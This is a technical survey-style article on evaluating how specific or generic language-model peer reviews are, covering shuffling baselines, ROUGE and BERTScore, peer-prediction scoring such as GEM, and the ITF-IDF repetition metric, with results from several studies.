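These are good results for the grouping step. Its prompt states that all the criticisms concern one paper. This was false for the mixed groups and should, if anything, have encouraged merging. But as Gusev points out, the check can't detect wrong merges among criticisms of the same paper, and those are the harder cases.

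The 0.1% and 0.2% figures do not measure the share of stock complaints in ICLR reviews. Under the grouping prompt, two criticisms can join only if they raise the same problem in the same element of the paper, so that one fix would answer both. The prompt expressly forbids merging two complaints because they are of the same kind, and one of its examples keeps two missing baselines apart because the baselines have different names. Under the extraction prompt, each paraphrase must stand alone, keep any dataset or baseline that the reviewer mentioned, and name the thing in question instead of saying "the method". A stock complaint can therefore pick up the paper's nouns during processing, even if the reviewer's own sentence had few.

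When Gusev loosened the rule to count any two criticisms of the same part of a paper as shared, the overlap between reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper rose from 12.0% to 33.6%. There is no corresponding figure for the mixed groups, though that figure would be more relevant to stock complaints.

Gusev also repeated the same-paper analysis using only the criticisms that GPT-6 Luna had labelled specific. The overlap fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.1% for 2026 and from 21.3% to 20.6% for 2027, so remarks that name nothing in the paper can't explain much of the agreement, or of its rise between those years. But a criticism counts as specific if it names a concrete element such as a table or dataset, and the Basin40 comment probably does.

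### How close the other paper is

The choice of the other paper can change the shuffled rate as much as the matcher can. For instance, the stock request to account for melting snow can match only if the other paper is also about rivers.

For the Nature family, Liang and colleagues chose the other paper from the same journal and subject category. How similar the two papers are depends on the journal. In *Nature Immunology*, the other paper is at least about the immune system. But about half of the Nature-family papers came from *Nature* and *Nature Communications*, which cover all the sciences, and there the other paper could be about almost anything in the same broad category. The 0.43% is an average across closely and loosely matched papers, and the study doesn't break it down by journal.

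For ICLR, the other paper only had to come from the same year, so the human reviewers of both papers filled in the same form. ICLR's 2023 form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, so every reviewer had to comment on these topics. When Gusev deleted this field from the 2023 reviews, the overlap between reviews of the same paper fell by 1.1 points. As a control, deleting the questions field from the 2024 reviews lowered it by only 0.2. Some agreement between reviewers evidently comes from the form. Shuffling within the same year leaves the form unchanged, so this agreement isn't mistaken for knowledge of the paper.

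The other paper in a shuffle can also be too similar to the original. Suppose a second group of researchers trained a different network on Basin40 and made the same mistake with the Velm. The Velm comment would then match a human review of their paper, although it fits only those two papers. When papers are this similar, some of the overlap that remains after shuffling comes from real faults they share. The most informative design would report the shuffled rate at several levels of similarity, for example for papers on the same dataset, in the same subfield and anywhere in the conference. This would separate comments that match only among similar papers from those that match everywhere.

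### Shuffling the human reviews too

A single shuffled rate is hard to interpret without $q$, but two of them are more useful. Suppose researchers shuffle the model reviews and the human reviews of the same papers, use one matcher for both, and compare equal numbers of comments. If generic comments from the model and from humans match with the same chance, $q$ cancels:

$$\frac{\text{shuffled rate, model}}{\text{shuffled rate, human}}=\frac{g_{\text{model}}\,q}{g_{\text{human}}\,q}=\frac{g_{\text{model}}}{g_{\text{human}}}$$

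If human reviewers' overlap on ICLR papers were 2% after shuffling, for instance, GPT-4's 3.91% would mean that it made generic comments about twice as often as they did. No study described so far reports overlap after shuffling for both a model and human reviewers.

Assuming an equal $q$ probably favours the model. Human reviewers share habits, such as asking for ablations, so one human's stock comments have a good chance of matching another's. GPT-4's stock comments were more often about topics that humans rarely raise. Its shuffled rate would then understate how generic its comments were compared with those of human reviewers.

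### Using shuffled pairs to test a metric

Shuffling can also test a measure of similarity. Two reviews of the same paper should score higher than two reviews of different papers. If they don't, the measure is no use for judging whether a model's review resembles a human's.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, made this comparison with human reviews of ICLR papers. They scored all 5,884 pairs of reviews that shared a paper and 277,419 pairs that didn't, a random tenth of the total, using ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE measures shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text and averages the cosine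 similarities.

| Metric | Same paper | Different papers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.4148 | 0.2188 | 53% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.0973 | 0.0285 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.1899 | 0.1154 | 61% |
| BERTScore | 0.8403 | 0.8468 | 101% |

ROUGE clearly separates the two groups, but BERTScore barely does, and the small difference it shows is in the opposite direction from the expected one. Lin and colleagues suggest that BERTScore may be responding to the standard language of reviewing, which is the same for every paper.

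ROUGE's success is less impressive than it looks. Two reviews of the flood paper will both contain "river", "rainfall" and "Basin40", if only because reviewers usually begin with a summary, so ROUGE would score them as similar even if they had no criticism in common. It can detect that two reviews concern the same paper, which is much easier than detecting whether they raise the same problem. Inserting such nouns into a review would also raise its ROUGE score.

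Lin and colleagues also take the ROUGE scores of four language models as a sign that the models use information from the paper. The models' ROUGE-1 scores, between 0.34 and 0.39, are well above the 0.22 for human reviews of different papers. But each model review's score comes from the human review of the paper that it matched best, while the human figures are averages over all pairs, so the comparison favors the models.

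Part of BERTScore's trouble is its narrow range. In theory it runs from −1 to 1, but *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that real scores fall in a much smaller band. To correct for this, the researchers used a kind of shuffle. They paired a million random sentences with other random sentences, took the average score $b$ as the zero point, and rescaled each score $R$ to $(R-b)/(1-b)$. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order, so Lin and colleagues' reviews of different papers would still score slightly higher.

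This matters because researchers have used BERTScore to measure how generic a model's reviews are. *Reviewer2* (2024) defines the specificity of a set of $m$ reviews as the average drop in BERTScore when each is paired with human reviews of other papers:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\max_n \text{sim}(r_i,h_i^n)-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max_n \text{sim}(r_i,h_j^n)\right]$$

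Here $r_i$ is the model's review of paper $i$, $h_i^n$ is the $n$th human review of that paper, and sim is BERTScore. The system trains one language model to write questions that a review should answer, and another to write the review from the paper and those questions. Specificity rose during training with the questions and fell without them. The study concludes that training without the questions makes reviews more generic.

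The trend may be real, since averaging over many reviews can reveal a small effect. But BERTScore responds far more to style than to the paper. In the same study, training a model on human reviews raised its BERTScore on ICLR papers from 68.45 to 79.40 (out of 100), although it was given the same extracts from the papers.

By comparison, the drop after re-pairing is small. *TreeReview* (2025) tested seven review-writing methods on 80 conference papers and found BERTScore drops of 1.79 to 2.63 points, from scores of about 84 to 85. The researchers had chosen papers on topics as varied as possible, which should have made the drop large. The smallest drop came from a method that used Liang and colleagues' own prompts. That approach lost about 2% of its BERTScore, compared with 90% or more of its hit rate in the original shuffling test.

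*RECOM* (2026), which tests metrics on answers to Reddit questions, found the same pattern outside peer review. Language models' answers had raw BERTScores of 85.3% to 86.6% against human replies, while randomly re-paired answers scored 84.2%. The paper recommends reporting the random baseline next to every BERTScore.

It also found that a metric can pass a shuffling test, confirming that an answer belongs to its question, and still be nearly useless for deciding which language model answers best. The cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings, the kind of measure that Baumann and colleagues use for reviews, separated real pairs from random ones by more than two standard deviations, but the models differed on it by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

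## Shuffling as a measure of shared information

Shuffling is a standard way in statistics to measure how far two things depend on each other. In a large set of papers, each with one model review and one human review, re-pairing the reviews at random breaks the link between reviews of the same paper but leaves every complaint as common as before. The shuffled pairs therefore show what the true pairs would look like if the two reviews were unrelated, and the gap between true and shuffled pairs measures how far the reviews depend on each other. If the reviewers don't consult each other, this dependence has to come from something they share, usually the paper.

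### A comment that often matches but carries no information

Information theory has a measure for this. The *pointwise mutual information* of two outcomes $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{PMI}(x;y)=\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The top of the fraction is how often the two outcomes occur together on the same paper. The bottom is how often they would occur together after a shuffle. If these are equal, the PMI is zero. *Mutual information* is the average over all combinations of outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs:

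$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\text{PMI}(x;y)$$

It is measured in bits, and it is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Suppose a model and a human each review the same 100 papers, and we record which of them makes each of two complaints (the numbers are invented):

| Complaint | Both | Model only | Human only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use more datasets | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Training and test data overlap | 8 | 2 | 2 | 88 |

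The model's hit rate is 80% for both complaints (72 out of 90 and 8 out of 10). But the human asks for more datasets on 80% of all papers, so the model's requests would match just as often on the wrong papers. The PMI of a match is log₂(0.72 / (0.9 × 0.8)) = 0. The other three cells also equal their chance values, so the mutual information is zero. For the overlap complaint, one match in 100 papers would be expected by chance, but there are eight. The PMI of a match is log₂(0.08 / (0.1 × 0.1)) = 3 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.26 bits.

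Suppose both reviewers ask for more datasets mainly when a paper has too few, so that the top row becomes 78, 12, 2 and 8. Each reviewer makes the request as often as before and in the same words, but the mutual information rises from zero to 0.14 bits, more than half the value for the overlap complaint. Mutual information shows that a comment depends on the paper, but a comment can depend on the paper without being specific, as with the reviewer who picks true complaints from a stock list.

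### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

The same subtraction predates model reviewers and comes from *peer prediction*, the study of how to pay people for judgements that nobody can check. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, considered raters who label objects as good or bad, such as students who grade each other's work in an online course. If raters earn money whenever they agree, they can all earn it by answering "good" every time without looking.

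Dasgupta and Ghosh's solution needs several objects per rater, hence the name *multi-task* peer prediction. In its simplest version, a rater earns 1 for agreeing with another rater on the same object and loses 1 if their answers on two different objects agree:

$$\text{payment}=\mathbf{1}[\text{agree, same object}]-\mathbf{1}[\text{agree, different objects}]$$

Raters who always answer "good" get 1 − 1 = 0, and raters who toss a coin average zero. Suppose half the objects are good and each rater is right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of shared objects and 50% of the time across different objects, so their average payment is 0.32. If 90% of the objects are good, agreement across objects rises to 70% and the payment drops to about 0.12. By the same logic, a careful reviewer would earn little for a complaint that is true of nearly every paper.

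Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended this to more than two possible answers. They start from a table of the gaps between true and shuffled pairs:

$$\Delta_{ij}=P(i,j)-P(i)\,P(j)$$

Every row and column of this table sums to zero, because the true and shuffled pairs contain each answer equally often. A rater who always gives the same answer therefore scores zero on average, whatever the other rater does.

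Rewarding only exact matches can encourage misreporting when different answers are correlated. If one student gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it a 2, so both can gain by reporting 1 whenever they think 1 or 2. In data on 104 grading questions from online courses, the condition that rules this out held for about a third of the questions with three options and none of those with more. Shnayder and colleagues therefore count any pair of answers with a positive $\Delta$ as a match. They prove that no strategy then scores higher on average than honest reporting, and that answering without looking at the work scores strictly lower.

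The proof assumes that the objects are interchangeable until someone examines them and that raters don't know which ones will count for the bonus or the penalty. It also assumes that raters can base their answers only on the intended quality. Shnayder and colleagues admit that this last assumption often fails in practice, since students could grade an essay by its length.

Papers differ in topic, and the title alone reveals the topic. Suppose two reviewers read only titles and both write, for every river paper, that it should account for melting snow. They will agree more often on the same paper than on different papers, so they will be rewarded. Subtracting their agreement on different papers removes the reward for making the same comment on every paper, but not for making the same comment on every river paper.

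### From counts to a language model's probabilities

These payments also require a short list of possible answers. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the designer of Shnayder and colleagues' scheme must know, for each pair of answers, whether they occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Nobody can tabulate this for whole reviews, because hardly any two are identical.

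Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, got around this by using a language model's probabilities. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. The researchers put one review in the prompt and computed the probability of another review of the same paper. The more the first review helps predict the second, the higher its score. When they swapped in a review of a different paper, the average score fell significantly.

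Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a metric called GEM, short for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information:

$$\text{GEM}(x,y)=\log P_{\text{LM}}(\hat y\mid\hat x)-\log P_{\text{LM}}(\hat y)$$

Here $x$ is the review under test and $y$ is a human review of the same paper. The difference estimates their PMI, and its average over many papers estimates the mutual information. No shuffling is needed, because the second term already gives the probability of the human review when the review under test is unknown. If the language model already assigns a high probability to a request for more datasets, a review under test that makes the same request adds almost nothing to the estimate. The estimate is only as accurate as the language model's probabilities, which may be poor.

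The hats mean that GPT-4o has first rewritten each review as a list of short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes…" or "The reviewer suggests…". It is instructed to leave out the paper's topics, methods and findings. This removes differences in style and should also stop reviewers from getting credit for copying nouns from the paper, since the Basin40 comment would become a plain question about hyperparameters. But the Velm comment would also lose its references to the river and the table, and might become "The reviewer criticizes overlap between training and test data". GEM therefore measures whether two reviewers made the same kinds of points, and misses much of what makes a comment specific. Unlike the hit rate, it also counts shared praise.

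### Conditioning on the abstract

Rewriting doesn't remove the topic entirely. A review that discusses proofs makes it likelier that the next reviewer will too, simply because the paper is theoretical. Xu and colleagues' remedy is a variant called GEM-S, which gives the language model the paper's abstract $z$ in both terms:

$$\text{GEM-S}(x,y)=\log P_{\text{LM}}(\hat y\mid\hat x,z)-\log P_{\text{LM}}(\hat y\mid z)$$

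A review that only repeats the abstract should now score close to zero. In a stricter version, $z$ also includes a summary of the strengths and weaknesses the authors mention.

Lu and colleagues had already tried conditioning on the abstract, using ICLR 2020 reviews written before ChatGPT was available. Human reviews scored highest, then GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5's, and conditioning widened the gap between human and model reviews. Xu and colleagues also tested Yelp restaurant reviews. Swapping in a review of another restaurant lowered GEM by 0.52 standard deviations, but by only 0.28 when the language model was given the type of restaurant. Some of the original drop was therefore probably due to differences in the type of food.

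The abstract is one possible choice for $z$. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) instead conditions on answers sampled from a language model. In peer review, this would mean crediting reviewers only for what they add to a routine review written by a language model.

### Cut, padded and rephrased reviews

To test GEM, Xu and colleagues took 300 papers from ICLR 2023 with three human reviews each, and scored one review against the other two. They then altered that review in six ways and scored it again. For comparison, GPT-4o also graded each review directly, with the full paper in front of it. The table gives the average change in standard deviations:

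| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Replace it with a model review of the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase it with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase it with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Pad it with empty introductory sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

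The third row is the most relevant to generic comments. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote those reviews from the abstract alone, yet the GPT-4o judge rated them higher than the human ones. This change lowered GEM-S scores more than any other. None of the six changes adds stock criticisms to a real review, so the experiment tests for generic comments only indirectly.

The drops are also small. Removing half of a review's sentences lowers its GEM score by only 0.4 standard deviations, so GEM is better suited to comparing averages over hundreds of reviews than to judging a single one.

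GEM's resistance to padding depends on which model does the rewriting. When Llama 3.2 90B replaced GPT-4o as the rewriter, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14 standard deviations and rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised it by 0.12. The rank correlation between GEM and an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews also fell, from 0.43 to 0.27. GPT-4o as a judge correlated more strongly with the grades on the same reviews, at 0.54, so GEM's advantage is that its scores are harder to inflate.

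### How models ranked on ICLR 2023 papers

Xu and colleagues then had 20 language models review the same 300 papers, and called the resulting ranking GRE-bench. These are some of the scores:

| Model | GEM | Given the abstract | Given the abstract and the authors' own claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.77 | 11.52 | 5.89 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 24.11 | 9.53 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.76 | 9.61 | 4.47 |
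| GPT-4o | 20.08 | 7.62 | 2.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.28 | 6.31 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.28 | 7.23 | 1.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.31 | 5.25 | 0.52 |

All of these models are long out of date, so the fall in scores from left to right is of more lasting interest than the ranking. Claude 3 Opus's score fell by more than half once the abstract was known, and by more than three quarters once the authors' own claims were known too. Several large models beat the average human reviewer in the first two columns, but humans came first in the third. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models list the contributions and limitations that authors state themselves, which human reviewers often don't bother to repeat.

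The order also depends somewhat on which language model supplies the probabilities. Claude 2 ranked seventh on GEM with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and third with the 8-billion-parameter version, although the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

Later researchers have adopted the method more than the ranking. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for model reviewers, cites GEM as a response to the lack of a gold standard. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models in general, scoring each model by how much its answers help predict those of other models.

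Xu and colleagues planned to update GRE-bench every year with new reviews, but this has become harder. They warn that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would unfairly get the top score. Gusev's results suggest that many ICLR reviewers now use language models, so models might score higher on a new edition by resembling the ones reviewers used.

### Asking whether two reviews share a paper

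Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, went back to actual shuffling. They show a language model two reviews and ask whether these come from the same paper or from different ones. The score is

$$\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1$$

where TPR is the share of true pairs it recognises and TNR is the share of shuffled pairs it recognises. Answering "same paper" every time gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, just as always answering "good" does in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. The score is a lower bound on one form of mutual information.

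Robertson and Koyejo tried this on reviews written by GPT-4o mini. Good reviewers were instructed to review faithfully, and bad ones to distort the paper or make little effort, for example by giving generic responses. On ICLR papers, the average scores of the two groups differed by 1.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for an estimator of the same kind as GEM. When GPT-4o mini judged quality directly without seeing the paper, it rated the bad reviewers higher.

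The results for individual reviews were much weaker. A pair of faithful reviews outscored a pair with one bad review only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The GEM-like estimator scored 48%. In the nine other tasks, which were all translation or summarisation, the new score reached 70% to 77%.

Robertson and Koyejo also warn that a reviewer could raise the score by adding as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not. In peer review, as with ROUGE, inserting the paper's own nouns could be enough to raise the score.

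## Scoring comments by how rarely they recur

The hit rate, GEM and the other measures described so far compare two reviews of the same paper. An inverse-frequency score uses only one reviewer's comments, collected across many papers, and is higher for comments that recur less often. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed ITF-IDF, the version that later researchers have mostly used or adapted, in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*.

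### From search engines to reviews

ITF-IDF adapts TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula that search engines have long used to pick out the words that characterise a document. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 20 papers, "the" occurs in all of them, so the logarithm is ln(20/20) = 0. If "Basin40" occurs only in the flood paper, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3.

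Du and colleagues replaced words with *segments*, which are the sentences of a review, and turned the factor for repetition within a document upside down. A word that a paper uses over and over probably describes its subject, but a point that a reviewer makes over and over is padding. A segment therefore loses credit if it recurs in its own review, and also if it recurs in reviews of other papers:

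$$\text{score of segment }i\text{ in review }j=\log\frac{n_j}{O_i^j}\cdot\log\frac{m}{R_i^j}$$

ITF-IDF averages these scores over the segments of each review, then averages the results over all the reviews. There are $m$ papers, each with one review, and review $j$ has $n_j$ segments. Segment $i$ of review $j$ occurs $O_i^j$ times in that review, and $R_i^j$ of the $m$ reviews contain it.

Reviewers hardly ever repeat a sentence word for word, so both are "soft" counts, which add up similarities:

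$$O_i^j=\sum_{k=1}^{n_j}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{sim}(s_i^j,s_k^j)\ge t\right]\text{sim}(s_i^j,s_k^j)$$

$$R_i^j=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_p\text{sim}(s_i^j,s_p^l)\ge t\right]\max_p\text{sim}(s_i^j,s_p^l)$$

The similarity of two segments is the cosine between their embeddings. $O$ is the sum of a segment's similarities to every segment in the same review, ignoring values below the threshold $t$. $R$ is the sum of its similarities to the most similar segment in each review, again ignoring values below $t$. Both sums include the segment's similarity of 1 to itself, so neither count can fall below 1.

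Du and colleagues computed the embeddings with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small network they chose for its speed. They set $t$ to 0.5 because segments above that value seemed to them to mean similar things. This is weaker evidence than Liang and colleagues had for their matcher, which they checked against thousands of hand-labelled pairs.

### A worked example

Suppose a model reviews 20 papers and writes 25 segments about each. With natural logarithms, which fit the published scores, four kinds of segment score as follows:

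| Segment | $O$ | $R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar in any review | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Nothing similar in other reviews, but similarity 0.7 to four other segments of its own | 3.8 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Similarity 0.7 to a segment in nine other reviews | 1 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Similarity 0.7 to a segment in all 19 other reviews | 1 | 14.3 | 1.1 |

In the third row, for instance, $R$ is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, and the score is ln(25/1) × ln(20/7.3) = 3.22 × 1.01, or about 3.2.

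If every review from the model includes a request for more datasets, the datasets comment belongs in the bottom row. The Velm and rainfall comments belong in the top row, although one of them is false. The Basin40 comment is harder to place. If every review contains the same complaint about hyperparameters with only the dataset's name changed, the comment's score depends on how much a new name changes the embedding.

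The score drops sharply at the similarity threshold. A segment with a similarity of 0.49 to something in each of the other 19 reviews counts as unique and scores 9.6. At a similarity of 0.51, $R$ rises to 10.7 and the score falls to 2.0.

### Humans and three models on 20 papers

Du and colleagues applied the score to part of ReviewCritique, their dataset of reviews of 100 natural language processing papers. The papers were submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023, and half were accepted. The dataset has 380 human reviews. For 20 of the papers, it also has a review each from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, written from a prompt with ICLR's reviewer guidelines and two sample human reviews.

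To get a human score, the researchers drew one review at random for each paper, computed ITF-IDF, and averaged the results of five such draws. They also tried four thresholds:

| Reviewer | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.7$ | $t=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.22 | 6.04 | 8.45 | 9.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.87 | 4.09 | 7.61 | 9.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.81 | 3.82 | 6.67 | 8.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 3.37 | 6.46 | 8.42 |

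(The main text gives 3.34 for GPT-4 at the threshold of 0.5, but the appendix gives 3.37.) The order is the same in every column. The figures date from early 2024 and all three models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current reviewers.

If every review had 25 segments and none repeated itself internally, an average of 6.04 would mean that a segment resembled one in about three of the other 19 reviews. GPT-4's score would mean a resemblance in about nine.

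Claude 3 Opus seldom reused a sentence but often made the same point in different words. At a threshold of 0.99, where only near-copies count as repeats, it scored 98% as high as the humans. At 0.5, where looser matches also count, it scored 68% as high.

Some of the difference between models could be due to review length. At 0.99, where hardly any repeats are counted, GPT-4 still scored only 8.42, about what a review of 17 entirely unique segments would get. Dividing each score at 0.5 by the score at 0.99 roughly adjusts for length, and gives 64% for the humans, 45% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 40% for GPT-4. The humans still score higher than the models, but Claude no longer leads Gemini.

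The scores in the main text cover the whole review, including the summary and the praise. Du and colleagues also scored each section separately and found that the models' scores dropped sharply on clarity because the models praised the writing of every paper. For 15% of the papers, the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer (the senior researcher who weighs up the reviews) agreed that the writing was hard to follow.

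The gap may partly reflect the number of writers. Each model wrote all 20 of its reviews, while the human reviews came from many people, who repeat each other less than a single writer repeats their own comments.

### What experts found in the same reviews

ReviewCritique also contains a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. Forty NLP researchers, all of them experienced reviewers, read the papers and marked each review segment as deficient or not. A deficient segment contains a factual error, offers nothing constructive, makes an overly subjective or offensive judgement, or criticises the paper without evidence. Two people labelled each paper's reviews independently, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. The annotators then sorted the deficient segments into 23 types, of which four bear on generic comments:

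| | Human reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 11,376 | 1,611 |
| Deficient segments | 6.27% | 13.97% |
| *Share of deficient segments:* | | |
| Out of scope | 4.35% | 30.49% |
| Superficial | 2.66% | 9.42% |
| Vague critique | 9.26% | 7.17% |
| Duplication | 0% | 4.93% |

An out-of-scope segment asks for methods, experiments or analyses beyond what the paper set out to do. A superficial one suggests that the reviewer only skimmed the paper. Since models also had more deficient segments overall, the gaps are wider than they appear in the bottom rows. Out-of-scope requests made up just over 4% of all segments in the model reviews, compared with 0.3% in the human reviews, and superficial remarks made up 1.3% compared with 0.2%. Even vague critiques, which claim that something is missing without identifying it, were more common in the model reviews as a share of all segments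 (1.0% against 0.6%).

None of these labels means exactly "generic". An out-of-scope request can be generic, such as a request to try the method on languages other than English, which is out of scope for many papers and would fit most English-only work. But a reviewer can also ask for an out-of-scope experiment that makes sense for only one paper. Du and colleagues do report that the models' suggestions in the weaknesses section tended to apply to most NLP papers. Their example is the complaint that a focus on pretrained models might limit a method's use in fields that have no such models.

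The models made some other mistakes less often. "Inexpert" statements, which show a lack of knowledge of the field, accounted for 18.23% of the deficient human segments and 6.73% of the deficient model segments. The models never cited a wrong or unsuitable reference. Du and colleagues attribute this to the same habit, since a reviewer who stays superficial and names no other work has few chances to make either mistake.

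In the models' reviews, 17.73% of segments were deficient for accepted papers and 10.14% for rejected ones. Human reviewers showed the opposite pattern, with 5.26% for accepted papers and 7.40% for rejected ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the models made the same superficial criticisms of every paper, and that these were more often wrong about the good ones. This fits the higher hit rates that Liang and colleagues found for rejected papers. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from only ten accepted and ten rejected papers.

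The comparison between humans and models has two further weaknesses. A separate group of annotators labelled the model reviews, so that nobody would realise which reviews came from a model, and this group may have been stricter. The human figures also cover all 100 papers, not just the 20 that the models reviewed. These problems probably don't explain differences as large as sevenfold or fifteenfold, but they might explain the smaller difference in vague critiques.

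### Why a longer review scores higher

A segment gets the highest possible score when $O$ and $R$ are both 1. The ceiling is therefore ln $n$ × ln $m$, and it rises with the length of the review and the number of papers:

| Papers | Segments per review | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 9.6 |
| 80 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 993 | 10 | 15.9 |

A review with only one segment always gets the lowest possible score, zero, because ln(1/1) = 0. If a reviewer of the flood paper wrote only the Velm comment, as a single sentence, the review would score zero even though it pointed out the paper's worst flaw. With two segments, it couldn't score above 2.1, well below GPT-4's average. A reviewer can raise the score by splitting a long comment into several sentences, provided they are different enough from one another.

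The number of papers has a similar effect. Adding papers on unrelated topics raises ln $m$ for every segment but adds little to $R$, so the score goes up even though the reviews of the original papers haven't changed.

*AAAR-1.0* (2024), a benchmark of research tasks for language models, shows how much such choices matter. It reports ITF-IDF for the listed weaknesses alone, on 993 papers from all areas of ICLR 2023:

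| Reviewer | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|
| Human | 7.69 |
| GPT-4o | 5.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.88 |
| o3-mini | 5.85 |
| o1-preview | 5.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.98 |

The human score is higher than the 6.04 in Du and colleagues' study, but this does not show that ICLR reviewers in 2023 were more specific than those in ReviewCritique, because the ICLR collection is 50 times larger, covers more topics and includes only weaknesses. The human score may be slightly too low, because the researchers deliberately kept a weakness twice if the reviewer mentioned it twice, which raises $O$.

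The formula as printed in *AAAR-1.0* also lacks a threshold, so even faint resemblances would count. Without a threshold, $R$ grows roughly in proportion to $m$, so the size of the collection drops out of the fraction $m/R$ and scores stay low. Du and colleagues' human reviews scored only 1.22 at a threshold of zero. *AAAR-1.0* reports a score of 7.69, so it probably did use a threshold.

The models in this benchmark read each paper in pieces of 2,000 or 3,000 words, listed the weaknesses of each piece, and then merged the lists. This makes the lists longer, which raises the maximum possible score, but a model that makes the same complaint about every piece also raises $O$. An automated reviewer from *The AI Scientist*, an earlier system for automating research, has the model criticise its own draft and combines several drafts into one. With GPT-4o as its underlying model, it scored only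 2.23, far below GPT-4o on its own. Combining drafts might have lowered the score by favouring points that several drafts share, which would often be stock ones, or just by shortening the lists, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The same benchmark also measured how closely each model's comments matched those of human reviewers. For each weakness a model listed, the researchers found the most similar weakness in each human review of the paper, then averaged the cosine similarities. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest ITF-IDF of all the models but the highest average similarity, at 44.59%, ahead of GPT-4o at 42.09%. The model that repeated itself most from paper to paper thus appeared to agree slightly better with human reviewers than the others did. A stock complaint is moderately similar to almost anything a reviewer might write, so comparing embeddings gives it a moderate score on every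 paper.

### Rare comments that are wrong

The formula does not refer to the papers. If someone reassigned all 20 reviews to the wrong papers, the hit rate would fall sharply, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shuffling test, but ITF-IDF would not change. A program that filled every review with random sentences from an encyclopedia would rarely repeat itself and would score close to 9.6, far above the human reviewers.

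A valid criticism can also score low. Suppose 15 of the 20 papers report no tests of statistical significance, and a careful reviewer points this out each time. If the 15 remarks have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, each scores about 2. The low score is correct as a measure of specificity because the remark is generic, but a reviewer who wanted a higher score would have to leave out some true criticisms.

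ITF-IDF can also overlook a generic comment. $R$ counts only reviews by the same reviewer or, for human reviewers, the one review drawn for each paper. A model that asks for more datasets in just one of its 20 reviews therefore gets full credit for the request, even if half the reviewers in the field make it too. The score measures how much a reviewer repeats itself, which is only indirect evidence that its comments are generic.

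*TreeReview* provides a practical example. Its system breaks the task of reviewing into a tree of narrower questions about the paper, answers them and combines the answers. The researchers scored whole comments, which can run to several sentences, and not single sentences as Du and colleagues had. They kept the threshold of 0.5 but used a different embedding network, all-mpnet-base-v2. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro match each comment against a merged list of the human reviewers' main criticisms. A match counted only if the machine-written comment was at least as specific as the human one. All the systems here ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and reviewed the same 80 papers:

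| System | ITF-IDF | Comments that match a human's | Human comments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARG without its refinement stage | 5.37 | 6.02% | 15.40% |
| TreeReview | 4.62 | 32.10% | 21.68% |
| Direct request for weaknesses | 4.48 | 9.47% | 9.87% |
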